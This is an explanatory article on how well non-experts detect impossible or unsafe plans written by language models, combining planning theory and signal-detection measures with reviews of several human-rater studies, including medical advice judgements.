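# How reliably non-experts judge plans written by AI models

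## What it takes to judge a plan before it is carried out

A plan is an ordered set of actions meant to achieve a goal from a given starting situation. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, write plans for errands, travel, medical treatment, laboratory experiments, robots and other software. The people who decide whether to follow these plans often do not know the field. For example, a traveller may review an itinerary for a country she has never visited, or an office worker may approve commands that a software agent is about to run. Companies that develop language models also collect many such judgements and train new models on them, so a mistake that many people make when judging plans can affect the plans that later models write.

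A reader who judges a plan before it is carried out has to work out from the text alone what would happen. Once someone has followed a recipe, by contrast, anybody can taste the soup. Automated planning, the branch of computer science that builds programs to find and check plans, has an exact account of what the reader has to work out. That account fits plans in plain language well enough to show where a reader who doesn't know the plan's subject runs into trouble.

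### The parts of a plan

Suppose the goal is a glass of milk on the kitchen table. At the start, the milk is in the fridge, the fridge door is shut, an empty glass is on the table, and a person is standing by the table with both hands free. A model proposes four steps: walk to the fridge, take out the milk, carry it to the table, and pour it into the glass.

Each step in a plan has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can do it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To take milk out of the fridge, a person must be at the fridge with the door open and a hand free, and the milk must be inside. Afterwards the milk is in the person's hand and no longer in the fridge. The goal is what must be true at the end of the plan, in this case that the milk is in the glass and the glass is on the table.

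A domain model is knowledge of which actions are possible, what each requires and what each changes. Very little of it appears in the text of a plan. The four steps above never mention a door, and a reader notices the gap only by using the knowledge that nobody can take milk out of a shut fridge. Nearly everyone knows this, though experiments with household plans have tested how often people actually use it. A plan for a centrifuge or a hospital pharmacy can have the same kind of gap, but most readers don't know enough about those domains to notice it.

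### Checking a plan step by step

With the domain model in hand, the check is mechanical:

1. List the facts that hold at the start.
2. Take the next action and test whether all its preconditions are on the list. If one is missing, stop.
3. Update the list: strike out the facts that the action ends and add those it brings about.
4. Test the safety limits, both while the action is under way and after it.
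5. Go back to step 2 until no action remains, then test whether the list contains everything the goal requires.

*On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) gives the core of checking a plan in set notation. If *s* is the set of facts that hold now, an action *a* can go ahead when prec(*a*) ⊆ *s*, meaning all its preconditions are in *s*. The next situation is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), which is the old facts without those the action deletes, plus those it adds.

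The check of the milk plan stops at the second action. The person has reached the fridge, but the door is still shut, so "door open" is not on the list. If a reader adds a step for opening the door, the remaining actions can be carried out and the plan passes the goal test.

Checking safety limits takes more care than checking the goal, because a plan can breach a limit partway through and still meet it at the start and end. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a program that checks plans automatically, and one of its examples is a battery whose charge must never fall below a critical minimum. The charge rises and falls along a curve as different activities draw on it. Unless the charge changes at a constant rate during an activity, readings at the start and end do not show whether it fell too low in between.

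A proper check also yields a reason. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023), a set of planning tests for language models, counted a model's rejection of a flawed plan as correct only if the model also named the first action that could not be carried out and at least one precondition it lacked, or a part of the goal that the plan left undone. It would be sensible to require the same of people, since a rater who rejects the milk plan because she dislikes milk has reached the right verdict without finding the flaw.

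Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, simulated plans written by language models, one action at a time from the initial situation. Of the invalid plans, 58.3% broke a rule of the domain at the first action. That figure comes from the models and puzzle-like domains they tested, but it is a reason to check the opening of a plan as carefully as the complicated part.

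### Four ways a plan fails

The milk plan as first written is not executable because the preconditions of at least one action do not hold when the plan reaches it. A different plan might run from start to finish and still miss the goal, for instance if it ends once the carton is on the table. *PlanBench* likewise sorts plans into those that reach the goal, those that run but do not reach it, and those that cannot run.

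A plan can also reach its goal unsafely. The repaired milk plan fills the glass but leaves the fridge open, so the rest of the food gets warm. A plan is unsafe if a person or machine can carry it out but doing so causes harm or breaks a safety limit. In the formal system of Howey and colleagues, breaking such a limit makes the plan invalid, because the limit is part of the action's definition. In a kitchen or hospital, the action goes ahead whether or not anyone wrote the limit down, so unsafe plans should have their own category.

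Finally, a plan can be sound in general and wrong for a particular person or machine. The milk errand is fine unless the drinker has an allergy. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) describes a robot that carries light and heavy balls between rooms and whose gripper may have an internal fault. A faulty gripper can lift only the light balls. The plan is correct for the robot as designed, and general knowledge about robots will not reveal that this one cannot follow it. Trying again will not help, because the fault is permanent and every attempt to lift a heavy ball will fail. Once the fault is added to the domain model, the plan can be rejected like any other that cannot run, but the checker has to know about this robot's fault to add it.

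### Why checking is easier than finding, and when it is not

Checking a plan against known rules takes one pass from the first action to the last. Lin and colleagues classify this as a polynomial-time task, meaning that the time a computer needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the combined size of the problem and the plan.

Finding a plan can be far harder than checking one. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied problems in the style of STRIPS, an early formal language for planning. He proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects and always works the same way, and the planner knows the starting situation and all the rules. With *n* true-or-false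 facts, there are 2ⁿ possible situations, and the shortest plan may pass through exponentially many of them.

Nobody would read a plan that long, so the more relevant question for human judges is whether there is a plan of at most *k* steps, where *k* is small enough to write the plan out. Lin and colleagues list this problem as NP-complete. A proposed plan is quick to check, but no one knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and no one has proved that such a method is impossible.

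These results describe the worst case. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that many planning programs do well in practice across a wide range of domains, and Bylander found some classes of problem that are easy, including a version of the block-stacking puzzle (unstack everything, then build the goal stacks from the table up). Checking a plan can also be hard. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) covers plans that must be made by breaking a large task into smaller ones using approved methods, as when a treatment has to follow a protocol. Deciding whether a given sequence of actions could have been made this way is NP-complete, even if the sequence itself can be carried out. Showing that a plan is the best one is also harder than showing that it works, because the checker has to rule out every better alternative.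 A rater asked whether a plan is good may be judging whether it works, whether it follows the approved methods, or whether it is the best one.

An ordinary list of steps is easier to check than to write, which is the main reason to hope that people can supervise plans they could not have written. But this depends on knowing the rules, meaning what each step requires and what it changes. Nguyen and colleagues studied plans for which some of the rules are uncertain. If *K* preconditions or effects may or may not be real, there are 2^*K* possible sets of rules, so ten uncertain items give 1,024 sets. The plan may work under some sets and fail under others. In their worked example, which has two actions and three uncertain items, the plan succeeds under six of the eight sets, a robustness of 0.75 if all eight are equally likely. If there is a 90% chance that the first action needs a fact that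 is false at the start, robustness drops to 0.55.

Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that an action whose preconditions fail has no effect and that the plan continues. Under the usual convention, one impossible action ruins the plan, so the plan succeeds under only four sets and, with the 90% estimate, has a one in ten chance of success. According to *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models*, computing the robustness of a plan is #P-complete in general, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a large logical puzzle rather than finding one.

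A non-expert is in a worse position than this mathematics implies. Nguyen and colleagues assume a modeller who can mark which rules are in doubt. Someone new to a field usually cannot, because she has never heard of the missing precondition. In practice she guesses at one plausible set of rules and checks the plan against it. She may do this quickly and without error, but her verdict is only as reliable as her guess about the rules.

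### Who counts as an expert

The expertise needed to judge a plan is therefore knowledge of the domain model, meaning the available actions with their preconditions and effects. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) separates this knowledge from the other part of planning, which is putting the right actions in an order that works. A logician may be excellent at ordering actions but know nothing about the actions of a dialysis nurse. The paper also remarks that when no one has specified the domain, human judges often give the benefit of the doubt to a plausible plan that could not be carried out. This is a passing observation rather than a measured result, but one would expect it of people who have to fill in the rules themselves.

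A mismatch between the rater's model of a task and the planner's can cause errors in both directions. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) describes a robot whose plan is the best possible by its own model, while the person watching has a different model. She may be mistaken about the robot's goal, the current situation, or what its actions do, and a good plan then looks wasteful or baffling to her. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses the same mismatch to explain why people find some plans inexplicable. Both works are about sound plans that look wrong, but a faulty model will also make some wrong plans look sound to a rater.

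A non-expert rater judges a plan without having the domain model for it, whatever other skills she has. An expert rater has training and practice in the plan's domain. Studies also use labels for participants that don't establish whether they are experts. A crowdworker does small paid tasks through an online platform, but may be an expert on some plans, as a retired electrician would be on wiring. An ordinary user is the person who asked for the plan and will live with it. He is often not an expert on the general rules, but he knows his own kitchen, budget and allergies best, so he can catch a plan that is wrong for him when a specialist would let it through. An experienced AI user knows the habits of language models, for example that a confident tone is little evidence that a plan is right. That may make her warier, but she still needs medical knowledge to recognize that two medicines in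 a plan interact.

When an experiment gives lay participants all the rules, as the usual block-stacking tests do, they have the complete domain model, and the result measures how carefully and persistently they apply it. To measure how well they judge plans without knowing the rules, a test has to leave the rules out.

### Measuring a rater's errors

A rater can approve or turn down a plan, and the plan can be flawed or sound, which gives four outcomes. Here are made-up results for a rater who judged 100 plans of each sort:

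| | Rater approves | Rater turns down |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flawed plans | 30 (false acceptances) | 70 (correct rejections) |
| 100 sound plans | 80 (correct acceptances) | 20 (false rejections) |

The rater approves 30% of the flawed plans, which is her false acceptance rate, and rejects 20% of the sound ones, which is her false rejection rate. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who approves every plan has a false rejection rate of zero. If 90% of the plans are sound, he is also right 90% of the time without reading any of them.

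Psychologists therefore combine the two rates in a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of flawed plans rejected) − z(share of sound plans rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0. For the rater in the table, d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.20) = 0.524 − (−0.842), or about 1.37. A rater who turns down flawed and sound plans equally often has a d′ of zero, however strict or lenient she is. Now suppose the same rater is in a hurry and gives more plans the benefit of the doubt, so that she rejects 48 of the flawed plans and 8 of the sound ones. Her d′ is about 1.35, practically unchanged. She can tell the plans apart as well as before, but her false acceptance rate has gone from 30% to 52%. A study that reports only one of these numbers can mistake a change in leniency for a change in skill. (At shares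 of exactly 0% or 100% z is infinite, and researchers have to apply a small correction.)

The risk that an approved plan is flawed also depends on how many of all plans are flawed. At the rates in the table, if half of all plans are flawed, 27% of the plans the rater approves are flawed. If a tenth are flawed, 4% of the approved plans are. Better models can therefore make approved plans safer even if raters get no better at judging them.

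### Ratings as training material

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The developer has a language model write two or more answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to answers that people are likely to prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to carry out a plan in this basic form of the method. If most raters prefer the four-step trip to the fridge because it is shorter, the reward model will tend to give higher scores to plans that leave out the door.

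## Detecting plans that cannot be carried out

In four experiments published between 2022 and 2025, researchers showed people plans written by language models and recorded whether they noticed the ones that would not work. In two, the participants worked on puzzles whose rules the researchers had fully explained. In the other two, they read plans for housework and errands. Everyone knows something about these tasks, but the machine that was going to carry out the plans had its own rules.

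The models in these experiments range from GPT-2 and GPT-3 to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. People's reactions to the bad plans are still useful evidence, even though the rates at which these models wrote them are out of date. However, a stronger model may make mistakes that are rarer and harder to notice.

### Puzzles with known rules

Blocksworld is a block-stacking puzzle that planning researchers have used for decades. Blocks stand on a table or on each other, and a hand moves them one at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one and the goal is to have the blue block on the red. A plan that begins by picking up the blue block fails immediately. A correct plan moves the red block to the table, then stacks the blue block on it.

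Valmeekam and colleagues gave puzzles of this kind, with three to five blocks, to people they recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. In their first experiment, 50 people each tried to solve one puzzle without help, after reading the same rules that the language models received and seeing a worked example. Thirty-nine of them (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, though the participants weren't asked for the shortest plan. GPT-4, the best model tested in that 2023 study, solved about 34% of the puzzles in the same set. The participants were therefore better at the task than the model, unlike most non-experts who supervise one.

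The second experiment tested how advice affects such people. Forty-nine worked alone, while 48 others saw a plan suggested by GPT-4, said whether they thought it was correct, and then submitted a plan. Three of the 48 accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of those three submitted it as their answer.

Three out of 48 is 6%, but the false acceptance rate is presumably higher, because some of the 48 would have seen a correct suggestion and had no error to catch. In describing the experiment and its instructions, Valmeekam and colleagues do not report how many people saw a wrong suggestion. If GPT-4's suggestions were wrong as often as its plans were in general, about 32 people saw a wrong one and the false acceptance rate was about 9%. Even then, so small a sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 25%. The number of people who turned down a correct suggestion is also missing,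 so d′ cannot be calculated.

The conditions were about as favourable to careful checking as an online study can make them. The instructions warned that the AI agent made mistakes and recommended pen and paper. Participants earned a $1.50 bonus only if their plan succeeded. Most importantly, they had to submit a working plan, and anyone who had already solved the puzzle on paper could compare the AI's suggestion with their own solution. People seldom do that much work before approving a plan in ordinary life.

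The suggestions did not noticeably help, either. Valmeekam and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in accuracy, time taken or reported workload. The groups could have been too small to reveal a modest benefit, but there is no sign that checking GPT-4's plan was less work than making one.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, studied people who judged plans without having to write any. Their 30 participants, also from Prolific, worked on the gripper puzzle, in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. The robot can only move to another room, pick up a ball, or drop one, but it is difficult to keep track of what earlier steps have changed. In one ten-step sample plan, the robot picks up ball 3 with its left gripper, drops it in the next room, and two steps later picks up ball 2 with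 the same gripper. If the plan left out the drop, the robot could not pick up ball 2, but a reader would notice only if she remembered that the left gripper was still full.

Each participant practised in a demonstration and then judged eight plans, two from each of four planners. One planner was a conventional planning program whose plans were always correct. The other three used GPT-4o, and the researchers showed one correct and one wrong plan from each. A wrong plan either contained an impossible action or failed to reach the goal, so the scores do not separate the two kinds of failure. Participants earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones.

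| Planner | What participants had seen when they decided | Correct decisions out of 2 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | The plan | 1.76 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | The plan | 1.52 | 76% |
| GPT-4o with explanation | The plan, whether it was correct, and why | 1.76 | 88% |
| GPT-4o with refinement | The plan and a partly rewritten version | 1.38 | 69% |

The second row is the best measure here of how well people check a plan by themselves. Chen and colleagues do not separate false acceptances from false rejections, but each participant saw one sound plan and one flawed plan from GPT-4o, so the two rates must add up to 48%. That makes d′ at least 1.4 (arithmetic), which is its value if both rates are 24%. The made-up rater in the worked example of d′ has about that much skill. Participants rejected the conventional program's plans 12% of the time. If they rejected GPT-4o's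 sound plan equally often, they accepted its flawed plan 36% of the time.

The rise in accuracy from 76% to 88% in the third row shows that people usually accept a correct verdict they have just read, not that explanations help them find faults. Participants learned whether a plan was correct after judging it when they used the plain GPT-4o planner, but before judging it when they were given an explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, knowing which plans were faulty. A typical one stated that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 to room 1. Explanations that a model writes without being told its plan is wrong would need a separate test.

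Participants who saw explanations still decided against the correct answer about one time in eight, which is odd because the explanations gave them the answer. They may have clicked the wrong button, doubted the explanation, or accepted a faulty plan because they thought it was easy to fix. Some of the mistakes in the other rows probably have the same causes, so they are weak evidence of how well people can spot an impossible action.

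In the refinement condition, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line on, and participants then accepted or rejected the result. Accuracy was 69%, lower than for plain plans, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revision had repaired the plan and so read it less critically. Average trust in the planner was slightly higher with refinement, but not significantly so in statistical terms.

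The statistics also have some problems. The reported averages fit 29 respondents better than 30. The test statistic for the effect of explanations, Z = −4.59, would normally correspond to a p-value far below 0.001, but the printed value is 0.020. The small differences between rows are therefore weak evidence. The finding that people made the right decision on plain GPT-4o plans about three times in four is more reliable, at least for short puzzles with three kinds of action.

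### Household plans and a simulator's rules

Most people judge plans without a complete set of rules in front of them. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) had language models write plans for 88 household tasks, such as getting a glass of milk. The researchers tried to run each plan in seven virtual homes in VirtualHome, a simulator of domestic activities. For each model, ten crowdworkers also read the plans and answered yes or no to whether the steps would complete the task. They saw the plans in random order, mixed with some that people had written, and were not told where any plan came from.

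| Who wrote the plans | "Yes" answers from annotators | Plans the simulator could run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | 77.86% | 7.79% |
| People | 70.05% | 100% |
| GPT-3, with steps translated for the simulator | 66.13% | 73.05% |
| GPT-2, largest version tested | 29.25% | 39.40% |

The annotators approved most of the plain GPT-3 plans, but the simulator could run almost none of them. Even if the annotators approved every GPT-3 plan that would run, they must also have approved at least 76% of those that would not (our calculation). They approved only 70% of the human-written plans, all of which would run. Taken at face value, these figures mean the annotators did slightly worse than chance at telling which plans would run.

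Part of the gap between 77.86% and 7.79% comes from the simulator's limited vocabulary and is not a failure of judgement. VirtualHome could reject a plan because a precondition was missing, as with the shut fridge in the milk plan, or because it could not interpret the wording. It supports 42 basic actions and a fixed set of objects, so it could not interpret a step such as "microwave the chocolate milk", and it needed "switch on TV" where a model might write "open TV". A person can microwave chocolate milk, and the annotators had no list of permitted actions to check against. Huang and colleagues count both kinds of rejection in a single figure for executability.

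Their attempted fix gives some idea of how much of the problem was wording. They used a second language model to replace each step, as soon as GPT-3 wrote it, with the closest action the simulator allowed, and they gave GPT-3 a more relevant example to imitate. The simulator could then run 73.05% of the plans. Not all of the improvement came from wording, since the method also changed what later steps contained. But such a large rise would be hard to explain if most of the original plans had lacked a necessary action.

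Meanwhile, the annotators rated the translated plans lower. Huang and colleagues found two main sources of error in the output. The translation handled compound instructions badly, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, and some plans stopped too early because the simulator had no suitable action for the next step. The annotators were right to mark down plans that stopped early, because those plans did not complete the task. The human-written plans had a similar problem, because people had to write them with the simulator's limited set of actions. When the simulator's developers checked 100 of these plans, they judged only 64 to be complete.

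So the annotators did notice whether the steps would accomplish the task, but it is less clear how well they noticed missing preconditions. About 27% of the translated GPT-3 plans would not run, although every step came from the permitted list, and missing preconditions are a likely reason for many of these failures. The averages do not show whether annotators voted against those plans. Huang and colleagues report, without a count, that annotators sometimes approved GPT-2 plans that skipped obvious actions. For the task "go to sleep", GPT-2 wrote a single step, "go to bed". The researchers thought the annotators might be leaving out the same common-sense actions when they read the plan.

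The instructions also discouraged checking. Annotators were asked whether the steps could complete the task in any reasonable scenario, told that there were no correct answers, and invited to use their first intuition. In some reasonable scenarios the fridge door is already open, so an annotator could correctly approve even the four-step milk plan.

For these reasons the study is weak evidence that people cannot detect impossible plans. It is better evidence that a developer can learn very little from a high approval rate about whether a machine can follow a plan. GPT-3's plans nearly always failed in the simulator and the human-written ones never did, yet their ratings differed by only about the statistical error in either figure.

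### Errands planned by a software agent

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to the experience of using an AI assistant. Its assistant was a software agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and acted only in a simulation. The 248 participants, again from Prolific, gave it tasks that included two currency transactions, a credit card repayment, a television repair, a change of alarms, return flights to Amsterdam, and a week in Japan. For each plan, participants said whether they trusted that carrying it out would give a correct outcome.

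The study divided participants into four groups by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could intervene while the agent carried it out. Two groups, with 63 and 64 people, could not edit, so everyone in them judged the same six plans. The table below combines the published averages for these two groups, weighted by group size.

| Task | Researchers' assessment of the plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct outcome |
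|---|---|---|---|
| Currency transactions | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | Flawed | 84% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 94% | 43% |
| Alarms | Sound | 96% | 92% |
| Flights | Sound | 85% | 94% |
| Week in Japan | Sound | 81% | 15% |

On average, people trusted 87.3% of the flawed plans and 87.3% of the sound ones. They rejected 12.7% of each, which gives:

d′ = z(0.127) − z(0.127) = 0

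By this measure, the participants could not tell flawed plans from sound ones. They trusted some plans more than others, but the differences had little to do with quality. They trusted the flawed repair plan more than two of the three sound plans. He and colleagues did not calculate d′, but across all four groups they found a correlation of only 0.056 between a plan's quality and trust in it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

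The figure of zero is less exact than it looks. The study had many participants but only six plans, three of each kind, and three other flaws might have been much easier to see. All the flawed plans were also for tasks that people in a small pilot study had rated as riskier. Participants generally trusted a plan less when they thought the task was risky, which should have lowered their trust in the flawed plans and made detection look better. But banking and repairs also differ from alarms and travel in other ways, some of which may have made people more trusting.

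A bigger difficulty is that a plan could count as flawed even if a person could have followed it. The currency plan put buying euros and selling dollars under one main step, which would be a good instruction to a bank clerk. But the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The study's tutorial explained the plan format, and participants had to remember this rule and apply it to spot the problem.

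The last step of the repair plan was to send the customer the reservation number. The customer had asked for the number, so the step looks sensible, but the agent had no action for sending messages. In the sample run, it submitted a second repair request instead. To find this flaw, a reader needed to know which actions the agent had. He and colleagues describe a button that listed them as part of the editing screen, so people who could only read the plan may not have had it.

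The credit card plan is closer to an ordinary missing precondition. The user gives the last five digits of a credit card, and the plan never looks up the full number. The researchers write that the agent could not complete the task correctly without the number, but they also count about 75% of the runs as correct, so a participant who trusted this plan to give a correct outcome was right more often than not. The Japan plan has the opposite problem. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and a participant who expected trouble was scored as wrongly distrusting a good plan.

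A stricter comparison leaves out the doubtful cases and uses only three plans. The currency plan was flawed and never gave a correct outcome in these two groups, while the alarm and flight plans were sound and nearly always did. The calculated d′ for these three plans is about 0.3, which is above zero but far below the 1.4 or more in the gripper puzzle. It also depends on a single flawed plan.

The participants may also have had little reason to check the plans carefully. They received a bonus of £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct outcome, but none for judging a plan correctly. Those who could not edit had no way to improve a plan. However, the researchers had removed everyone who failed an attention check, so the remaining participants were probably more careful than the average person who approves an AI model's plan.

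Watching the agent work helped only partly. In the two groups that could not edit, only 16% of people distrusted the currency plan when they read it. After the agent had finished, 46% distrusted the outcome, but more than half still trusted it even though one of the two transactions had not happened.

He and colleagues score people's judgements for calibrated trust, giving one point for trusting a plan with the highest quality rating or distrusting any other plan. The average score was 0.50, the same as a person would get by trusting every original plan, since half of those plans were sound. The researchers found that calibrated trust was much higher for high-quality plans and take this to mean that people's trust was well calibrated in those cases. But people who approve nearly everything would get the same result.

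### Editing and experience

He et al. expected that editing would make people more critical, because working on a plan is a little like debugging a computer program. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their trust was no better calibrated than that of people who only read the plans, and it was worse for the alarm task.

Editing also damaged good plans. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 after participants had finished with it. All three sound plans started at 5. In the two groups that could edit, the average rating fell to 4.3 and 4.8 for the alarm plan, 4.6 and 4.8 for the flight plan, and 4.7 and 4.6 for the Japan plan. Some decline was to be expected, since ratings that start at the top of the scale can only stay there or fall. But the agent also set the alarms correctly for only 75% and 82% of the people who could edit, compared with 95% and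 89% of those who could not.

The flawed plans had room to improve, but only one did. The currency plan's score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 and 2.4 in the two groups. Fixing it required splitting one main step into two, which participants could do with a button on the editing screen, but only 10% and 13% of the runs in these groups ended correctly. The credit card plan hardly changed, and the repair plan got slightly worse. One participant found planning difficult and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

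The people who edited were less confident about the plans and reported more mental effort and frustration. Their lower confidence might have been useful if it had been specific to the flawed plans, but it was not. People who cannot tell which plans need work may damage good ones when they are asked to edit.

Experience with language models did not help people judge the plans either. Participants rated their own experience on a five-point scale, and the correlation between this rating and calibrated trust in plans was 0.053, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Experienced users trusted the assistant more than others did and thought the tasks less risky. People with more experience of automatic assistants were also somewhat worse at judging whether the agent's final outcome was correct.

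Experience may still help. The participants rated their own experience, and a score based on six yes-or-no answers is a rough measure of skill. Nearly everyone also approved nearly everything, so there was little variation for experience to explain.

### What the raters knew about the rules

The four experiments can be ordered by how much of the domain model the participants had. The approval rates in the last column are estimates based on the assumptions explained above.

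| Experiment | What participants knew about the rules | Flawed plans they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues, Blocksworld | All of them, and they had to submit a working plan | About 9%, if GPT-4's suggestions were typical |
| Chen and colleagues, gripper puzzle | All of them | Roughly 24% to 36% |
| He and colleagues, errands | Everyday knowledge and some of the agent's rules | 87% |
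| Huang and colleagues, housework | Everyday knowledge and none of the simulator's rules | At least 76%, by the simulator's standard |

People with all the rules caught most of the faulty plans, while people without them approved most of them. This is consistent with the domain model being what raters mainly need. It also suggests that familiarity with the subject can mislead. Most people know how to book a repair or make a bed, so plans for these tasks seem easy to judge, but whether the plans would run depended on the rules of a piece of software.

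The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in more than the rules. Both puzzle studies paid people for getting the answer right. The housework study asked for first intuitions, and the errands study paid nothing for a correct judgement. The Blocksworld participants were warned about the AI's mistakes and had a reason to work through the problem on paper. Any of these differences could lower the false acceptance rate even if everyone had the same knowledge. The puzzles also had few objects and few possible actions, so they may have been easier to check.

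The comparison is also partly circular, because a plan in the errands and housework studies could count as flawed for breaking a rule that the participants did not know or had no reason to think about. People will approve most of those plans, however carefully they read. The high approval rates are still informative for anyone who has to approve a plan for a machine, since they are in the same position. But the rates do not show that people would miss the same proportion of flaws that everyday knowledge could reveal, such as a fridge door that nobody opened.

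A direct test would give two groups the same plans, question and payment, but show the rules to only one group. None of the four experiments did this. If the group with the rules caught many more flaws, lack of knowledge would be the main problem, and a clear description of what the agent can do might solve much of it. If both groups approved the same faulty plans, the rules would not be enough, and people would need a reason to use them or a program that checks the plans for them.

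## Detecting plans that are unsafe

An unsafe plan can be harder to recognize than an impossible one, because a person may complete every step without noticing a problem, whereas an impossible plan usually fails at a step she cannot carry out. Suppose someone asks a language model how to clean a badly stained toilet, and it suggests pouring in bleach, waiting ten minutes, adding an acidic limescale remover, and scrubbing. Anyone can follow these steps, and they may well remove the stains, but the plan does not mention that bleach and acid together release chlorine gas.

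### Hazards the text leaves out

Every action in the cleaning plan passes the plan check's test, prec(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the last situation contains the goal. The plan is still unsafe because an intermediate situation contains both "bleach in the bowl" and "acid in the bowl", which would each be harmless alone.

A reader can find a missing precondition by comparing one action with the situation in which it starts. Finding a hazard such as bleach mixed with acid requires knowing which combinations of facts are dangerous, and a plan can contain many combinations. Twenty facts make 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2). A chemist doesn't go through them all, because she already knows to look for bleach and acid together. A reader without that knowledge has no reason to pause at that pair rather than any other.

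The danger in a plan often depends on a fact that the plan doesn't mention. A plan for back pain that includes ibuprofen suits most adults, but it can cause serious bleeding in someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin. A plan for tidying a study may put the encyclopaedia on a shelf that is only strong enough for paperbacks. To spot the danger, the reader needs to know both a general rule and a fact about this patient or this shelf. A non-expert often knows the fact, such as which pills she takes every morning, but not the rule that makes it matter. She may also know the rule but not the fact, as when a cook knows that nuts can harm an allergic guest but not that a sauce in the recipe contains them.

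A plan can also be unsafe because it omits a warning. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024) includes a question from an American football player who wanted to tape his hands to prevent injuries. GPT-3 suggested taping the fingers together so they could not move independently, and taping the palms. A doctor who answered the same question warned that tape can roll into a tight ring and cut off circulation. A player who does not know about this risk will probably think GPT-3's answer is complete.

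### Medical answers

Most of the evidence on lay judges comes from medicine, and it concerns single answers to single questions. Shekar and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted and doctors had answered on HealthTap, an online service. Four physicians marked each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate, or inaccurate. The researchers classed the 56% of answers with no "inaccurate" marks and at most two "maybe accurate" marks as high-accuracy, and the rest as low-accuracy.

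In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each read ten questions with one answer apiece, drawn at random from 30 answers of each kind. They did not know who had written the answers. They said whether each answer was valid and imagined being the patient who had received it.

| Who wrote the answer | Judged valid | Willingness to follow the advice, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.00 |
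| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 3.85 |
| Doctors on HealthTap | 81% | 3.68 |

If the low-accuracy answers count as flawed, the false acceptance rate is 87%. Participants turned down 13% of these answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, which gives:

d′ = z(0.13) − z(0.05) = −1.13 − (−1.64), or about 0.5

The participants noticed some difference in quality, but much less than people did in the gripper puzzle, where d′ was at least 1.4. They rejected the doctors' answers more often than the AI's bad answers.

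However, the 87% figure doesn't measure how often people accept dangerous advice, because some of the low-accuracy answers may have been incomplete or debatable rather than harmful. Three "maybe" marks and one "yes" were enough to put an answer in that group. The four physicians who marked the answers also knew that an AI had written them. Shekar and colleagues later gave the AI's and the doctors' answers to six other physicians without revealing the source, and these physicians found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four rated the AI's answers significantly lower than the doctors'. Some of the low-accuracy answers might therefore have passed a blind review, and participants who called them valid might have been right.

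Evaluators can disagree about drug advice too. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators classed as beginner, advanced and expert checked 70 chatbot answers about drug therapy for factual errors. They found errors in 46%, 33% and 56% of the answers respectively. A "beginner" in drug therapy is not necessarily a lay person, so the results are weak evidence about non-experts. But they show that a false acceptance rate can depend heavily on who decides what counts as flawed.

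The next steps that Shekar's participants intended to take also offered some protection. After a low-accuracy answer, they rated their tendency to look for more information at 3.88 out of 5 and their tendency to seek medical attention at 3.66. A patient who sees a doctor before acting has a chance to learn that the advice was wrong, although Shekar and colleagues treat visits prompted by a bad answer as a harm because some would be unnecessary.

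### Lay judges who caught most of the errors

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found much better judgement. They surveyed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, about 15 short chatbot conversations covering five health complaints. For each complaint, two of the chatbot's answers were accurate and one was inaccurate. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the advice was accurate. The table shows the share who agreed to any degree, with the two accurate answers averaged.

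| Complaint | Accepted the inaccurate answer | Accepted the accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | 36% | 75% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 83% |
| Rash | 22% | 76% |
| Child with high fever | 17% | 68% |
| Heartburn | 11% | 74% |

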